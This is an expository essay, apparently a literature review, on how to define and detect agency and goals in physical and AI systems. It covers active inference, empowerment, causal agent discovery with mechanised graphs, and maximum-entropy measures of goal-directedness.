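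The same scores split into risk and ambiguity. Risk is the divergence of the predicted observations from the preferred ones, and ambiguity is how unpredictable the observations are once the hidden state is known. The warm spot has a risk of 0.51 and an ambiguity of 0.69, and the cold spot has a risk of 0.92 and no ambiguity. If no action offers any information, minimising G amounts to maximising expected utility, with ln P(o | c) as the utility function. If all outcomes are equally preferred, minimising G amounts to searching for the most informative experiment. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) treats both as special cases of one principle. Despite its name, expected free energy is not an upper bound on surprisal, as *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* points out.

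An observer who sees the mouse in the cold spot could say that it likes the cold. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by putting the cheese in plain view. A mouse that wanted information should then prefer the warm spot, while one that likes the cold should stay where it is. The same experiment would work on a trained network without anyone looking inside it, unless training had already taught it a separate habit for each case.

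### Deriving agency from physics

*A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) claims that self-organising particles "will appear to minimise expected free energy". If this holds for too many systems, minimising expected free energy (G) can't be what makes something an agent. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) derives a version of this claim and shows how little the claim requires.

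They assume that a sufficiently detailed description of a system's surroundings fixes everything the system senses and does. They call such a system a precise agent, and argue that anything obeying classical mechanics qualifies. They also assume, for convenience, that the possible histories are countable. If h is the system's history so far and a is a future course of action, it follows that

$$-\log P(a\mid h)=\mathbb{E}_{P(s,o\mid a,h)}\big[\log P(s\mid a,h)-\log P(s,o\mid h)\big].$$

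The left-hand side is the surprisal of the action. The right-hand side comes from expanding that surprisal with the rules of probability, which produces two extra terms, one for the observations and one for the actions, both given the surroundings. Since the surroundings fix both, each has probability 1, so its logarithm is zero and the two terms drop out. The remaining terms are a form of expected free energy, so the most probable action always has the lowest score.

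This proof doesn't require the system to plan. Da Costa and colleagues interpret P(s, o | a, h) as the system's predictions and P(s, o | h) as its preferences, but P(s, o | h) only describes what tends to happen to the system, given its history. Under this interpretation, a robot that only twitches prefers whatever usually happens while it twitches. Da Costa and colleagues count this generality as a strength. They say that any reinforcement-learning agent that satisfies their assumptions behaves like an active-inference agent with some implicit predictions and preferences. This helps theorists compare algorithms in a common language, but it doesn't help an observer tell agents from other systems.

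Their formalism is more discriminating when a designer specifies predictions and preferences separately and the agent computes G from them. In their simulated maze, one upper arm pays $1,000 for each step spent there, the other costs $1,000 per step, and a cue in the bottom arm shows which is which. The agent has two moves. Visiting the cue first guarantees $1,000, while going straight to an upper arm yields either $2,000 or nothing. The active-inference agent visits the cue first. An agent that maximises expected reward has no preference about its first move, because every location has an expected reward of zero. If it also values information, it leaves the middle but is still indifferent between visiting the cue and going straight to an upper arm.

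A small change to the rewards removes these differences. If staying in the middle costs $1 and the bad arm costs $1,001, the reward maximiser behaves exactly like the active-inference agent. Da Costa and colleagues point this out, but object that tuning rewards by hand is arbitrary and impractical in complex environments. Their objection matters to an engineer, but an observer who sees a system visit the cue in this maze still can't tell which of the two agents it is.

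### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

Friston and colleagues sort behaviour into three grades by how a system chooses its actions. Reactive behaviour responds to the present situation without predicting what the response will lead to. A thermostat and a program that looks up the highest-scoring action for each situation in a table are both reactive. "Sentient" behaviour, in their narrow sense, means choosing actions by their predicted effects on the senses, using G. They leave open whether such a system feels anything. Intentional behaviour adds an intended endpoint, which is a hidden state of the world rather than a sensation. They suggest that insects might reach the sentient grade and mammals the intentional one.

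An intentional system plans backwards. It starts from the intended state and finds every state from which it could get there in one step, then every state from which it could reach those, and so on until the set includes its present state. This identifies which next states still lead to the goal in the shortest time. The system gives actions that lead elsewhere a penalty H, and chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(−G−H). The backward search uses only yes-or-no operations, so it takes little computation even when the goal is many steps away.

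Their first simulations reproduce a 2022 experiment in which Brett Kagan and colleagues connected neurons in a dish to the video game *Pong* and gave them unpredictable stimulation when they missed the ball. The simulated agent received 30 pixels as input. Its model specified that the world cycled through 40 hidden states and that three moves were available, but not what any of these looked like on the screen. After each miss, the pixels turned random. The agent missed the ball for the first 150 of 512 steps, then produced rallies of one to seven hits. In a wider and lower box, where it had to move earlier, its rallies never exceeded four. When the researchers made "the paddle meets the ball" an intended state, the agent managed rallies of four to six within about a minute of simulated time and played fluently after three minutes.

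The other simulations show what backward planning adds. In one, an agent explored a maze for 256 steps, sensing only whether each square was allowed or forbidden, and the researchers then gave it a target. The agent cut across a forbidden square when its preference against them was weak, but took a permitted route of about 20 steps when the preference was strong. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about rearranging balls on three towers, two agents attempted the same 100 problems. The one without an intended state solved none that needed five or more moves, while the one with an intended state solved them all.

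In the maze, the puzzle and the second version of *Pong*, the researchers supplied the goal, which they compare to telling a child what is expected of her. Their results are good evidence that an agent with an intended state behaves differently from one without, but they don't show how to find an intended state in a system that someone else trained.

The first version of *Pong* is more interesting because nobody gave the agent the goal of hitting the ball. It avoided misses because they led to unpredictable input, which has a high expected free energy. An onlooker would probably say it wanted to hit the ball. If misses had led to a predictable picture instead, the agent would have had no reason to avoid them. But the researchers had decided that misses would produce unpredictable input, so they had still chosen what the agent would pursue.

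Letting the agent learn its own model doesn't fully remove the designer either. In *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025) describe a method that builds a generative model from observations alone and apply it to a small arcade game, but rewards still mark the goal states and punishments mark the states to avoid. They also note that a system that keeps passing through a series of unstable resting points "will look as if it is goal-directed". This describes how the system moves and doesn't depend on whether it has a plan.

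The three grades separate the planner from the lookup table that copies it, because the table makes no predictions. But an investigator can no longer tell the grade from behaviour alone. To grade a trained network as sentient, an investigator would have to find predictions in it of what each available action would cause, and show that changing a prediction changes the choice. For the intentional grade, the investigator would also have to find a representation of the endpoint. If the *CoinRun* network represented the right-hand wall as its endpoint, changing that representation to a platform in the middle should send the character to the platform.

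Friston and colleagues seem to rule this out in advance. They class networks that map situations straight to action values as reactive, and say that an "unexplainable neural network" by definition could not act intentionally, because it has no precise model of hidden states. But training can produce such a model without anyone writing it into the network. Investigators who can't find the model may not know how to read the network, so their failure to explain it is weak evidence that it has no intended state.

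### How far ahead a system looks

Another proposed measure of goal-directedness is temporal depth, meaning how far into the future a system's generative model reaches, including futures that depend on what the system does. A hot cup of tea cools at a rate that depends only on how much warmer it is than the room at that moment. Someone who sips the tea to test it and then adds milk is comparing what would happen with and without the milk. On this view, natural selection is more like the tea than the drinker, since it favours variants that succeed now and doesn't compare possible futures.

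Depth of foresight is hard to measure. Both Tower of Hanoi agents looked only one step ahead when evaluating moves, but the backward search let one of them solve problems of eight moves or more. Counting steps of lookahead would give both agents the same score. Long chains of successful behaviour don't establish depth either, because the planner's lookup table would also produce them.

A network's internal activity may carry information about where the system will be several steps later even if the network predicts nothing. In *CoinRun*, for example, a network that reliably presses "right" will end up on the right, so its present activity may be correlated with its future position. To test whether the network acts on a prediction, an investigator would have to change the supposed prediction inside it and see whether its present action changes too.

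### Beliefs about beliefs

The fish that believes the water carries it to its food illustrates a gap in the theory. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024) argue in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* that such a system can't recognise itself as the source of its actions, because it has beliefs about its actions and surroundings but none about its own internal states. They define a metacognitive particle as one in which some internal states encode beliefs about other internal states.

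In a passive metacognitive particle, the higher-level states can influence the lower-level beliefs only by way of the particle's boundary with the world. An active one has a second boundary inside the first, and the inner part can act directly on the outer part's beliefs, for instance by making them more or less confident. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa compare this to attention. An active metacognitive particle can also represent how its internal states μ and its actions a go together, and they measure the strength of its sense of agency by

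$$\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\mu,a)\,\|\,Q(\mu)\,Q(a)\big).$$

The measure is zero if the particle's internal states and actions are independent under its beliefs, and rises as those beliefs link them more closely.

To apply this definition to a trained network, an investigator would have to identify one part that tracks another part's estimate of the world, then recover what the first part represents about the link between that estimate and the network's actions. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa suggest inferring a system's dynamics from recordings and checking them for nested boundaries, but they leave the exact mathematical conditions to later work. The definition may also be too easy to satisfy, because it equates a belief with a posterior, as did the definition under which the thermometer had beliefs. If an observer drew one boundary around the thermometer and a gauge that reads the height of its column,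 the gauge would seem to have a belief about a belief.

Even a reliable test for metacognition would not test for goals. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa distinguish agency from the sense of agency, and accept that the fish has a form of agency without a sense of agency. A network could steer towards the right-hand wall in every level without representing that it was doing so.

### Empowerment in a maze

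Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose active inference as a way to assess agency in AI systems. They require an agent's actions to rest on its beliefs and desires, to follow rationally from its model of the world, and to be explainable by its internal states. To put a number on agency they use empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can determine what it observes next:

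$$\max_{p(a_t)} I(A_t;O_{t+1}).$$

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits the action reveals about the next observation. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing actions, so the measure does not depend on how the agent actually chooses.

Their agent is in a T-shaped maze with cheese in one randomly chosen arm and an electric shock in the other. It can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm it can't leave, so it will keep observing the same thing whatever it does. The agent likes cheese, dislikes shocks and plans only one step ahead. It still visits the cue first, because the cue provides one bit of information.

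At the start, the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. Left and right both offer an even chance of cheese or shock, so the three actions give it only two distinguishable options. After the agent visits the cue, each action has a different and predictable result, and empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. In a trap, empowerment is 0. Wilson and colleagues label these scores intermediate, high and low agency, respectively.

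All three scores belong to the same agent at different points in the maze, with beliefs that the researchers set by hand, so no separate system fails the test. The agent scores lowest when it has just reached the cheese. An agent with the same beliefs that moved at random would get the same three scores at those points, so the measure can't distinguish a mouse that is seeking cheese from one that isn't.

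Wilson and colleagues consider a version called actual empowerment, which takes the agent's preferences into account. But an agent that loves cheese would always score 0, because it never varies its choice. They also report that in a standard software version of the maze, which describes each observation by position, reward and context, empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent moves. They suggest counting only the kinds of observation the agent has preferences about. That may help someone who designed the agent, but anyone trying to discover an unknown system's goals would need to know what it has preferences about before measuring its empowerment.

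An experimenter could use a simulator to calculate how much control the environment allows a trained network, without examining the network. In *CoinRun*, different button presses usually produce different images, so this score would often be high whatever goal the network was pursuing. Measuring how much control the network has according to its own model would require its predictions of what each action would cause, which is the same evidence the sentient grade requires.

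### Whether anything is at stake

Enactivists, who think mind develops from the self-maintaining activity of living things, object that all these models leave out why an outcome should matter to the system. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) set out this objection and try to answer it within the free-energy framework. They ask how an artificial agent could be the source of its own values, needs and goals. A bacterium swims towards food because it will fall apart if it doesn't get any. Its processes keep one another going, and each would break down without the others. By contrast, nothing the simulated *Pong* agent depends on is damaged if it misses the ball.

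In reply, Kiverstein and colleagues concede that a pair of swinging pendulums can minimise free energy. They call this "mere" active inference because the pendulums can't actively change their relation to their surroundings. In "adaptive" active inference, a system chooses actions that minimise expected free energy. They suggest that an artificial agent of this kind could have something at stake without a metabolism if it had self-sustaining habits. A habit such as drinking coffee every morning persists because the person keeps doing it, and weakens if they stop. An agent with a network of such habits would have its own standard of success, namely whether its actions kept the habits going.

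Their example is a simulated bacterium by Alexander Tschantz and colleagues, which balances running towards food against tumbling to gather information. It adjusts its behaviour according to how well it is doing, but its model includes a preference for food, and Kiverstein and colleagues don't claim that it maintains itself as a living cell does. They argue that networks of Markov blankets could capture self-maintenance, but they describe this argument as informal and leave concrete models to future research.

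Other enactivists doubt that such models are possible. Ezequiel Di Paolo and colleagues argue that organisms keep changing the range of states open to them as they develop, learn and acquire new skills, while a system that always returns to a steady state loses its history. Kiverstein and colleagues answer that some systems visit their typical states without ever settling into them, and could retain a history that way. No one has yet built formal models of this either, so the reply shows only that the free-energy framework may have room for stakes.

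A frozen policy fails the standard of self-sustaining habits whatever it does. Its parameters are fixed, so its tendencies don't strengthen with use or weaken with disuse, and crossing a *CoinRun* level does nothing to preserve the network. By this standard, success doesn't matter to the network, but the network might still take a long detour to reach the right-hand wall.

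## The causal view: agents would adapt if their actions had different effects

That detour would be evidence of a goal, because the network would have changed its moves once the usual ones stopped leading to the wall. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues use this kind of change to give a causal definition of an agent, which is roughly a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

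The causal view draws on Dennett's idea that an agent acts for reasons, meaning that it acts as it does because it expects a certain outcome and wants it. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably charge a different amount if its customers became more sensitive to price and the firm knew this. The rock that exactly fits the pipe would not adapt. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and water would flow past it.

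The robot that only twitches fails for the same reason, since it will make the same twitches whatever they lead to. A test that considers only what a system actually does can mistake an accidental result for a goal. Kenton and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier proposal by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, who treat a system as an agent if naming its objective gives a shorter description of its behaviour. That proposal also struggles with a system that makes a single choice between left and right, since "left" is already about as short as a description can be. The causal test can still be applied to such a system, by checking whether its choice changes when the effects of that choice change.

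### Variables and the mechanisms behind them

Kenton and colleagues use a mechanised causal graph to turn the definition into an experiment. Their example is a mouse in an icy corridor three squares long. The mouse starts in the middle and, in this version, can't see the cheese. It chooses left or right (D), and its position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75; otherwise it slips to the opposite square. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The graph has arrows from D to X and from X to U.

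D, X and U are object-level variables, which describe what happens on a single run. Each has a mechanism variable, written with a tilde, that sets how it responds to its causes. $\tilde X$ is the slipperiness of the ice, $\tilde U$ is how the cheese is distributed, and $\tilde D$ is the mouse's decision rule. Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms don't affect one another. This is sensible for ordinary physical processes, since moving the cheese doesn't make the ice more slippery. Kenton and colleagues drop the assumption because agents break it. If the mouse follows a different rule when the cheese is distributed differently, there is an arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$. Mechanisms can also form loops, as when two players each adjust their strategy to the other's.

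Experimenters intervene on the two kinds of variable differently. To intervene on X, an experimenter picks up the mouse and puts it on the left-hand square. The mouse has already chosen, so it can't adapt. To intervene on $\tilde X$, the experimenter spreads salt on the ice for hundreds of runs, and the mouse can learn from the early runs that it slips less. Once the mouse has stopped learning, the experimenter records its rule.

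If the mouse doesn't know about the change, its failure to adapt shows nothing. *Discovering Agents* says this in its explanations, and *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adds "if they were aware" to the wording of the definition. The 2025 paper applies the definition to AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It also uses it as the basis for what it calls functional agency, which concerns how a system works, not whether it has experiences. But the awareness condition makes negative results hard to interpret. A person can be told that the ice has changed, and a mouse can learn it by slipping. With an unfamiliar system, an experimenter may not know whether it failed to adapt to a change it knew about or never learned of the change.

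### What the mouse's choices reveal

If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The first term is the chance of reaching the right-hand square and finding the cheese there, and the second is the chance of slipping to the left and finding the cheese there. If the mouse chooses left, the probability is 0.30, so the mouse should go right.

If the experimenter changes q from 0.9 to 0.1, the two figures swap and the mouse should go left, which reveals the arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$. If the experimenter instead leaves q at 0.9 and makes the ice slippery enough that p falls to 0.25, the mouse should again go left, because aiming left is now the best way to end up on the right. This reveals an arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$.

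In general, the advantage of choosing right is

$$P(\text{cheese}\mid\text{right})-P(\text{cheese}\mid\text{left})=(2p-1)(2q-1),$$

and the mouse's choice depends only on whether this is positive or negative. Changing q from 0.9 to 0.6 cuts the advantage from 0.4 to 0.1, but the mouse still goes right. If p is 0.5, no change in q matters at all. An experimenter who tried only these changes would wrongly conclude that the mouse doesn't care where the cheese is.

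Both the ice and the cheese affect the mouse's rule, so we can't tell from the arrows alone whether it is pursuing position or cheese. To find out, Kenton and colleagues use a structural mechanism intervention, which changes a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its object-level causes. For instance, the experimenter could toss a coin after each run and give the mouse cheese on heads, wherever it had ended up, so that U no longer depended on X.

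They call an arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ terminal if it meets two conditions:

1. $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$ after structural mechanism interventions have cut off W's effects on the variables it directly influences.
2. $\tilde V$ stops responding to $\tilde W$ after such interventions have cut off V's own effects.

The first condition checks that W matters for its own sake. The second checks that V responds because of what it can bring about.

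The arrow from the cheese mechanism meets both conditions. It meets the first because U influences nothing else in the graph, so there is nothing to cut. For the second, the experimenter can put the mouse on a random square regardless of its choice, and moving the cheese then gives the mouse no reason to change its rule. The arrow from the ice fails the first condition, because once a coin toss decides whether the mouse gets cheese, the mouse has no reason to care how slippery the ice is. The cheese is therefore a goal and position is only a means. If the mouse also liked the right-hand square for its warmth, it would still respond to the ice after the coin tosses began, and the test would count position as a second goal.

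### The procedure step by step

Kenton and colleagues give one algorithm for discovering the graph and another for finding the agents in it. Together they amount to the following:

1. List the object-level variables and the mechanism of each.
2. Pick two variables from the full list, W and V. Hold all the others fixed by intervention, change W, and see whether the distribution of V changes. If it does, draw an arrow from W to V. If it doesn't, try other values of W and other settings of the fixed variables, and leave the arrow out only if nothing works.
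3. Do this for every pair, in both directions.
4. Check that each object-level variable has an arrow from exactly one mechanism. If not, the variables don't form a mechanised graph and the procedure stops.
5. Test each arrow between mechanisms against the two conditions above, and mark those that pass as terminal.
6. Wherever a terminal arrow runs from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$, label V a decision and W a utility. Any variable without a label is a matter of chance.
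7. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if a chain of terminal arrows connects them, ignoring which way the arrows point.

For the mouse, the procedure identifies one agent, with decision D and utility U, and leaves position as a chance variable. If three variables form a causal chain and their mechanisms never respond to anything, it finds no agents. Kenton and colleagues call the labelled result a game graph. A third algorithm turns a game graph back into a mechanised graph, and they prove that, under certain conditions, neither conversion loses anything, so a description of physical mechanisms and a description of decisions and goals carry the same information.

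### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct game graph under five assumptions. One is that every agent chooses the best available policy in every situation the experimenter creates, given what the other agents do. The procedure would treat a mouse that knew the cheese had moved but kept going right out of habit like the rock. Another assumption is that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. An experimenter who could move q only between 0.6 and 0.9 would not detect the mouse's goal.

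Agents must also break ties consistently. Suppose the mouse's steps have no effect, so left and right are equally good, but the mouse still happens to switch sides when the cheese moves. Because the response persists without the mouse's influence, the algorithm would delete the terminal arrow and miss a real agent.

A fourth assumption, that terminal arrows never enter the mechanism of anything except a decision, rules out false positives by stipulation. Without it, Kenton and colleagues can still guarantee that the algorithm will find a decision if the model includes something the agent cares about enough and the experimenter can change it in ways that alter the best policy and that the agent can respond to. But the algorithm may also find decisions where there are none.

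Electric current is a possible example. A current that can flow through either of two wires divides between them in the way that wastes the least energy as heat. If an engineer replaces one wire with a thicker one, the division changes to keep the waste as low as possible. A modeller who treated the wires' resistance as the mechanism for heat could end up representing the current as an agent that divides itself in order to stay cool. A convincing reply is that resistance affects the current directly and should be a separate variable, which would make the supposed agent disappear. But this correction relies on the modeller knowing the physics.

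The remaining assumption is that each agent can affect its own utility without going through another agent's choice of policy, and that no two agents share a utility. Kenton and colleagues show that the algorithm can misidentify agents when this fails. If a robot assists a human and both want whatever the human wants, the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. If a player can improve its own payoff only by changing how another player behaves, the algorithm labels the first player's decision as chance.

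Assumptions this strong are common in the field. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that experiments on behaviour can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. The result assumes that the observer sees everything and can design new environments, and that the agent maximises its utility perfectly in all of them.

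### Two agents where a modeller drew one

The procedure can correct a modeller's intuitions about which parts of a system are agents. Many reinforcement-learning systems have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues model the actor's goal as choosing the action with the highest predicted reward, and the critic's goal as making its predictions match the actual reward.

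If an experimenter changes what the actions lead to, the critic's best predictions change, so there is an arrow from the mechanism of the resulting state to the critic's rule. If the experimenter makes the same change but holds the critic's predictions fixed, the actor still chooses the action with the highest predicted value, so no arrow runs directly from the state's mechanism to the actor's rule. The terminal arrows therefore form two separate groups, and the algorithm identifies two agents with different utilities.

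The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a modeller might reasonably draw only the critic as an agent. In that diagram, the state and the reward don't lie on any path from the critic's decision to its utility, so under the standard analysis of incentives, the system isn't trying to influence them. This is clearly wrong about the system as a whole, which steers towards states with high reward. The two-agent graph shows that the single-agent analysis doesn't apply, but Kenton and colleagues leave to others the multi-agent analysis that should replace it.

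They also drew a coarser graph with one agent pursuing the reward directly, and said, without giving an argument, that it was accurate too. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) prove that the coarse graph is a valid abstraction of the detailed one, meaning that the two give the same distribution of outcomes for every intervention the coarse graph can represent. So the same system contains two agents at one level of detail and one at another, and both counts are correct.

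A similar analysis changed a conclusion about safety. Some researchers had proposed that a content recommender should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, hoping this would remove any incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the model comes from. If engineers trained it on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model's predictions and therefore the recommender's policy, so the recommender is adapting to the ways it influences people. The arrows between mechanisms show whether this happens, but the ordinary diagram does not.

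### The thermostat and its designer

An installed thermostat doesn't adapt if someone alters its heater so that it cools the room. It reacts to cold nights and open windows, but it follows the same rule even when its actions have different effects, so it is not an agent on its own. If its designers had known about the altered heater, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, a trained network whose parameters no longer change is usually not considered an agent on its own, but is considered one together with its training process.

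In an online discussion of Kenton and colleagues' paper, a co-author applied this reasoning to the spinal reflex, which would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. The reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its engineers. The co-author suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that can adapt without going through design, evolution or training again. Humans would qualify, but an ant that fights for its queen probably wouldn't. The co-author called these ideas half-developed, and the published definition doesn't include them.

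Including the creation process makes the test very easy to pass. If speakers were taller, carpenters would build taller lecterns, so Dennett's lectern passes when the test includes its carpenter. The rock would pass too if a plumber had cut it to fit the pipe. These results are reasonable as long as the goal is attributed to the carpenter or the plumber, but they don't show that the lectern wants something.

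Which object is labelled the decision or the goal can also depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. Leaving out only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out only the readings makes it the goal. They accept that these labels are relative to a frame, and in this example removing one variable is enough to change them.

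### Which variables are mechanisms?

MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom (Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt) also worked on *Discovering Agents*, raise several objections. The most serious is that Kenton and colleagues never say what makes a variable a mechanism. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, the mouse can see the cheese and goes to whichever side it is on. They argue that this has the same causal structure as the earlier example, since in both cases something about the cheese affects what the mouse does, which affects whether it eats. But the algorithm finds an agent only if the modeller calls the cheese's location a mechanism rather than an ordinary observation, so whether the mouse counts as an agent seems to depend on the label.

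Kenton and colleagues give their best reply in an appendix about repeated games. A gambler chooses a slot machine, receives a payout and chooses again. The gambler's rule for the second choice depends on the first payout, which depends on how the machines pay out. If a modeller leaves the first round out of the graph, an arrow remains from the payout mechanism to the gambler's rule. Treating the two rounds as instances of the same game then gives the mechanised graph. On this account, a mechanism is whatever stays the same across rounds, while object-level variables take new values each time.

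This works for systems that face the same situation repeatedly and learn only between rounds. A reader in the online discussion objected that agents that can plan can change their policy after a single event. For example, someone who reads that a shop has moved will go straight to the new address. A modeller could describe this as a new policy or as an old policy of following the latest information, and the repeated game doesn't show which is right. The objection therefore matters less for the mouse than for the agents people most want to test.

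### Degrees of agency

MacDermott and colleagues also object that the algorithm gives only a yes or a no, and they favour a score for how well a goal predicts behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues show that the causal approach can give graded answers too. They note that every variable counts as an agent if its utility is the same whatever happens, since any behaviour then maximises it. Such a description predicts nothing, so they reserve the term "non-trivial agent" for a variable whose policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. They also prove that, under some conditions on how a coarse model relates to a detailed one, grouping together parts whose mechanisms never respond to anything can't create a non-trivial agent.

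To measure degrees of agency, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, each with their own preferences about pollution. The citizens of each country voted on how much it should pollute. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the results by treating each country as a single agent with its own utility function. When the voting rule charged citizens for the costs their votes imposed on others, the prediction error was 95% lower than it would have been from always guessing the original pollution levels. When countries adopted the median vote, the error was 89% lower. When one citizen chosen at random decided for everyone, it was 9% higher.

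These figures fit the idea that some voting rules turn a population into something like one agent. But a country run by a random citizen would be hard to predict on any theory, so its poor score may reflect noise more than a lack of agency. The test is also too easy for the other two rules, because Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network to translate citizens' preferences into each country's utility function, then compared the result with a constant guess. A neural network that predicted pollution directly, without using national goals, would be a better comparison. Without it, the experiment can't show that the goals add anything to a goal-free description.

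### The cost of running the experiments

MacDermott and colleagues' last main complaint is that nobody can use the procedure in practice. In the online discussion, one of the authors estimated that its running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow roughly that way, but the published procedure may have to try every combination of the other variables for each pair. With ten two-valued variables, that could mean 5,120 different interventions, and with twenty, more than ten million. After every intervention on a mechanism, the experimenter also has to wait for the agent to adapt and then watch it long enough to estimate its new policy.

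Other agents add to the computation required. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese, where the best move for each depends on how the other makes its decisions. Mechanised graphs can represent this mutual dependence with a loop, but someone still has to work out what rational mice would do, and the standard methods take exponentially longer as the number of possible decisions grows.

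The author replied that the procedure is mainly valuable for clarifying concepts. An experiment that could be run in principle gives a definite meaning to the claim that something is an agent, even if nobody ever runs it. A modeller can also merge variables to make the graph smaller. The author expected that this could change the number of agents in the graph, but not whether there are any. This is a fair defence of the definition, and the recommender example shows that the procedure can expose a mistake even as a thought experiment. The procedure is less helpful when the system is unfamiliar and the modeller has no idea how it would respond.

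Related theorems suggest that such experiments could reveal a great deal if they were practical. Levine describes a method for reconstructing an approximate causal model of an agent's environment from the agent's choices. It works on any agent that performs close to optimally across a wide range of changes to that environment. In a follow-up, Richens, Everitt and Abel proved a similar result for agents that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals. Levine's method assumes unlimited access to the agent's exact action probabilities, whereas a real experimenter sees one action at a time. Levine lists the number of experiments this would take as an open problem.

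MacDermott and colleagues accept that changing the environment may distinguish a true goal from a false one when their own measure can't. A false goal can predict behaviour very well as long as it coincides with the true one, as reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end did in the *CoinRun* training levels. If an experimenter moves the coin away from that end, only one of the two goals can still predict what the network does.

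## The maximum-entropy view: a goal is real to the extent that it predicts

MacDermott and colleagues prefer a predictive measure, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), to the causal test. MEG measures how much better than chance an observer can predict a policy by supposing that it optimises a given utility function. It takes its philosophy from Dennett and its mathematics from inverse reinforcement learning.

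### Which goal, and how well pursued?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward or utility function that would explain observed behaviour. People can easily walk or drive but would struggle to write down a reward function for either, so engineers would like to learn the reward from examples. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that this is difficult because many reward functions fit the same examples. Some differences between them are harmless, such as multiplying every reward by ten. Others would change what a system ought to do, but perhaps only in situations missing from the examples.

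People also make mistakes. A driver who takes one wrong turn isn't following the optimal route to any sensible destination, so a method that assumes perfect driving may infer a very strange goal. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) avoid that assumption in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. They take averages from the examples, such as the average distance from a target, and find the most random policy that reproduces them. This policy favours actions with a higher long-term reward without always choosing the best one, and a mistake becomes exponentially less likely as the long-term reward it loses increases.

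"Causal" means that the method counts only the randomness in the action at each step, given what the system knows at that moment. Gleave and Toyer point out that maximising the entropy of the whole history would also count randomness in the world. A model mouse would then seek out icy squares just because slipping makes its path less predictable.

Ziebart and colleagues prove that their policy is the safest forecast for someone who knows only the averages, because it minimises the forecaster's surprise in the worst case. They also generated five flawed attempts to hover a simulated helicopter, each 100 steps long, and used two methods to recover a cost function from them. An older method searched for a cost function that made the flights optimal, but none existed, and the resulting controller flew badly. The controller based on the maximum-entropy cost function always flew at least as well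 as the flawed flights, and often better.

Neither method can show that a system has no goal. For the robot that only twitches, inverse reinforcement learning will still return whichever reward function fits best.

### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, allow for the possibility that a system has no goal. They compare two kinds of explanation. A device maps inputs directly to outputs, as in "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. The observer lists many possible devices and many possible agents, gives each a weight, and calculates how probable the observed actions are on average under each list. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

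$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{actions})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d},$$

where $M_g$ is the average probability under the agents and $M_d$ the average under the devices. A goal therefore has to predict better than goal-free rules do, which is what it takes to escape the charge of redescription.

By this standard the thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The policy network in AlphaGo, the program that plays go, is a clearer case of an agent. The network can play well without searching ahead, so it is purely reactive. But describing it as a device means listing a huge number of weights, while "it wants to win at go" is very short. By the same reasoning, a lookup table that copies a planner can count as an agent.

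In the experiments, a triangle moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent wants one of the balloons. It picks a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε (an "ε-greedy" policy), and the method averages over values of ε. The devices choose a move based on their last move and what is in front of them, which gives 24 situations and about 280 trillion deterministic devices. The numbers below are surprisals, so a lower number means a better explanation.

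| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, at 92% |

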